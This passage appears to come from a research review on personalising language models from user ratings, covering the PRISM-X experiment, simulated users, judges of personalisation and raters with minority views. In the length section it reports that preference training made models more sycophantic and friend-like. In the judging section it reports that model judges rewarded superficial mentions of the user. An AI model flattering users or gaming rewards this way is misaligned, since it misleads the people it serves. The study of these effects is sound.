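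How participants ranked the importance of qualities such as accuracy and creativity in the opening survey did not predict how much weight they gave to length. The rankings were still informative, since participants who ranked a quality highly gave better ratings to models that other people considered strong on it. But the survey did not ask about length directly, so it could only test whether people's general priorities predict this specific taste.

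### Personalised training with real users

Two years after the original study, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, re-recruited 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries to test models trained on their old ratings. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no further training
- the same model after direct preference optimisation (DPO) on everyone's PRISM choices
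- the same model after a personalised form of DPO
- a Llama model whose instructions described the participant, using either demographics or a summary by GPT-4o of the participant's profile and past choices

The personalised form of DPO learns a vector for each participant and places it in front of the prompt. Each vector is a weighted mixture of components that all users share, similar to the reward formula above. As in ordinary DPO, the reward stays implicit in the policy, so the study tests personalised training rather than a separate reward model.

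Participants wrote an opening message on each of four topics and picked the best of the four replies. They then continued all four conversations for at least two minutes and rated each from 0 to 100.

| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
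| Description of the user in the instructions | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Pooled training accounted for three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personalisation added 1.46 points, a small but statistically significant difference. The personalised model's lead in first choices was of borderline significance, and participants were not significantly more likely to rank it first after the full conversations.

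Even the 1.46 points may not come entirely from personal taste, because the personalised model also had extra parameters and a different training loss, and no participant tried a model with someone else's vector. On the other hand, the vectors came from about six conversations per person, and the experiment took place two years later. Changing tastes are probably not the main problem, since 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they wrote down in 2023 still applied.

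Length also affected the results. The two fine-tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model and 262 for the one given a description of the user. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the original, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. Both kinds of training made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants rewarded both traits. Training on personal data therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning surface features, because individuals reward them too.

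### Simulated users

Researchers often test personalisation with language models that simulate users, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant from that person's demographics, stated preferences and description of their values.

The simulated users put the four models in nearly the same overall order as the real ones, but they predicted individuals' rankings poorly. Kirk and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When GPT-4o read a participant's actual conversations and ranked the models, τ was 0.22, which means it ordered about 61% of pairs as the participant had. When it held its own conversations before ranking the models, τ fell to 0.11. Participants' own ratings matched their rankings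 from the same session with a τ of 0.57.

The simulated users were also strongly biased towards models listed first. Those that held their own conversations ranked the first model on the list best 44.9% of the time and the last model 7.2% of the time, although the order was random. When GPT-4o judged the real conversations, it ranked pooled training above personalised training, reversing the small difference that the experiment was designed to detect. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and better simulators exist, but results from simulated users alone are weak evidence of a gain in personalisation.

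### Judging whether a response is well personalised

A reward model for personalisation also has to recognise when a reference to the user improves a response. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) collected facts about real users from their chatbot conversations and had five language models write responses with and without the relevant facts. Three people compared the responses and judged 54.6% of the personalised ones to be no better than the generic ones.

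The researchers then trained small reward models on these judgments, but the rewards correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.3. The low agreement among the three judges (0.325) doesn't fully explain this. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three such judges has a reliability of about 0.59, so a perfect model could reach a correlation of about 0.77 with that average. A shortage of data may also contribute, since the study collected only 1,101 judgments of this kind.

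The judges were not the users, so their ratings show whether the personalisation seemed sensible to outsiders, not whether it suited the user. Several language-model judges also favoured a new surface feature, giving higher scores to responses that explicitly mentioned something about the user, such as an interest in machine learning in the opening line. People were almost indifferent to such mentions. A policy trained on those judges' scores could learn to mention users' interests without adapting the answer to them.

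### People whose judgments differ from the majority

Personalisation should matter most to people with unusual tastes, because a pooled model serves them worst. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual people's ratings. They used 46 datasets of English texts, which people had rated for qualities such as politeness or hatefulness.

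The algorithms were less accurate for people who disagreed more with others. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the squared error by 0.025, with the full rating range scaled to 1. On a 100-point scale, an algorithm that is typically off by 25 points would be off by about 30 for someone whose disagreement is one standard deviation higher.

Some of this gap may be unavoidable. Raters who click at random disagree with others and are impossible to predict, and the study doesn't separate them from people with consistent minority views. The datasets also contain no preferences between AI responses, so the result may not fully apply to them. But the result suggests that a personalised model's average accuracy can hide poor results for the people who most need personalisation.

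### Would longer histories or direct questions work better?

The best case for longer rating histories comes from work on images. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected an average of 365 ratings per person for AI-generated images. They tested their personalised model on pairs of images that different users had ranked in opposite orders. A model that gives everyone the same scores does no better than chance on these pairs. The personalised model got 61.4% right for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people, from whom it had only a small set of ratings.

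The study also included the comparison that *PRISM-X* lacked. The researchers used the model to improve image prompts for six users, who then chose between the resulting images. Images tailored to the viewer scored 1,065 on a chess-style rating scale, images tailored to another participant scored 1,038, and unmodified images scored 1,016. By these scores, an image tailored to the viewer would beat one tailored to someone else about 54% of the time, so the personal part of the benefit is real but modest, even with hundreds of ratings.

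The evidence on text is less encouraging. Chen and colleagues found no clear increase in accuracy as participants' histories grew, but few PRISM histories are long enough to show one. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that algorithms weren't detectably better at predicting the ratings of people who had rated more texts. That result is correlational, and people who rate a lot may differ from others in ways that hide any benefit of more data.

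Asking people directly could save much of this effort. A person can say in one sentence that they want short answers, whereas inferring the same preference from ratings might take hundreds of conversations. When people can't describe their taste, a system can ask them to compare well-chosen pairs of responses. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a method that picks each new pair based on the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights. People also seem to prefer being asked. In the *PRISM-X* survey, participants rated the acceptability of methods based on explicit preferences and ratings at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 52 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics.

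Chen and colleagues call asking people directly about length promising, but they had no such questions to test. A fixed answer would also be of limited use, because the length a person wants depends on what they ask the model. The model must also be able to use what it learns about a person. In *PRISM-X*, models given a description of the user in their instructions did worse than the original model, largely because their replies were shorter. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small models and did not optimise the instructions, so a stronger model might make better use of the same description.
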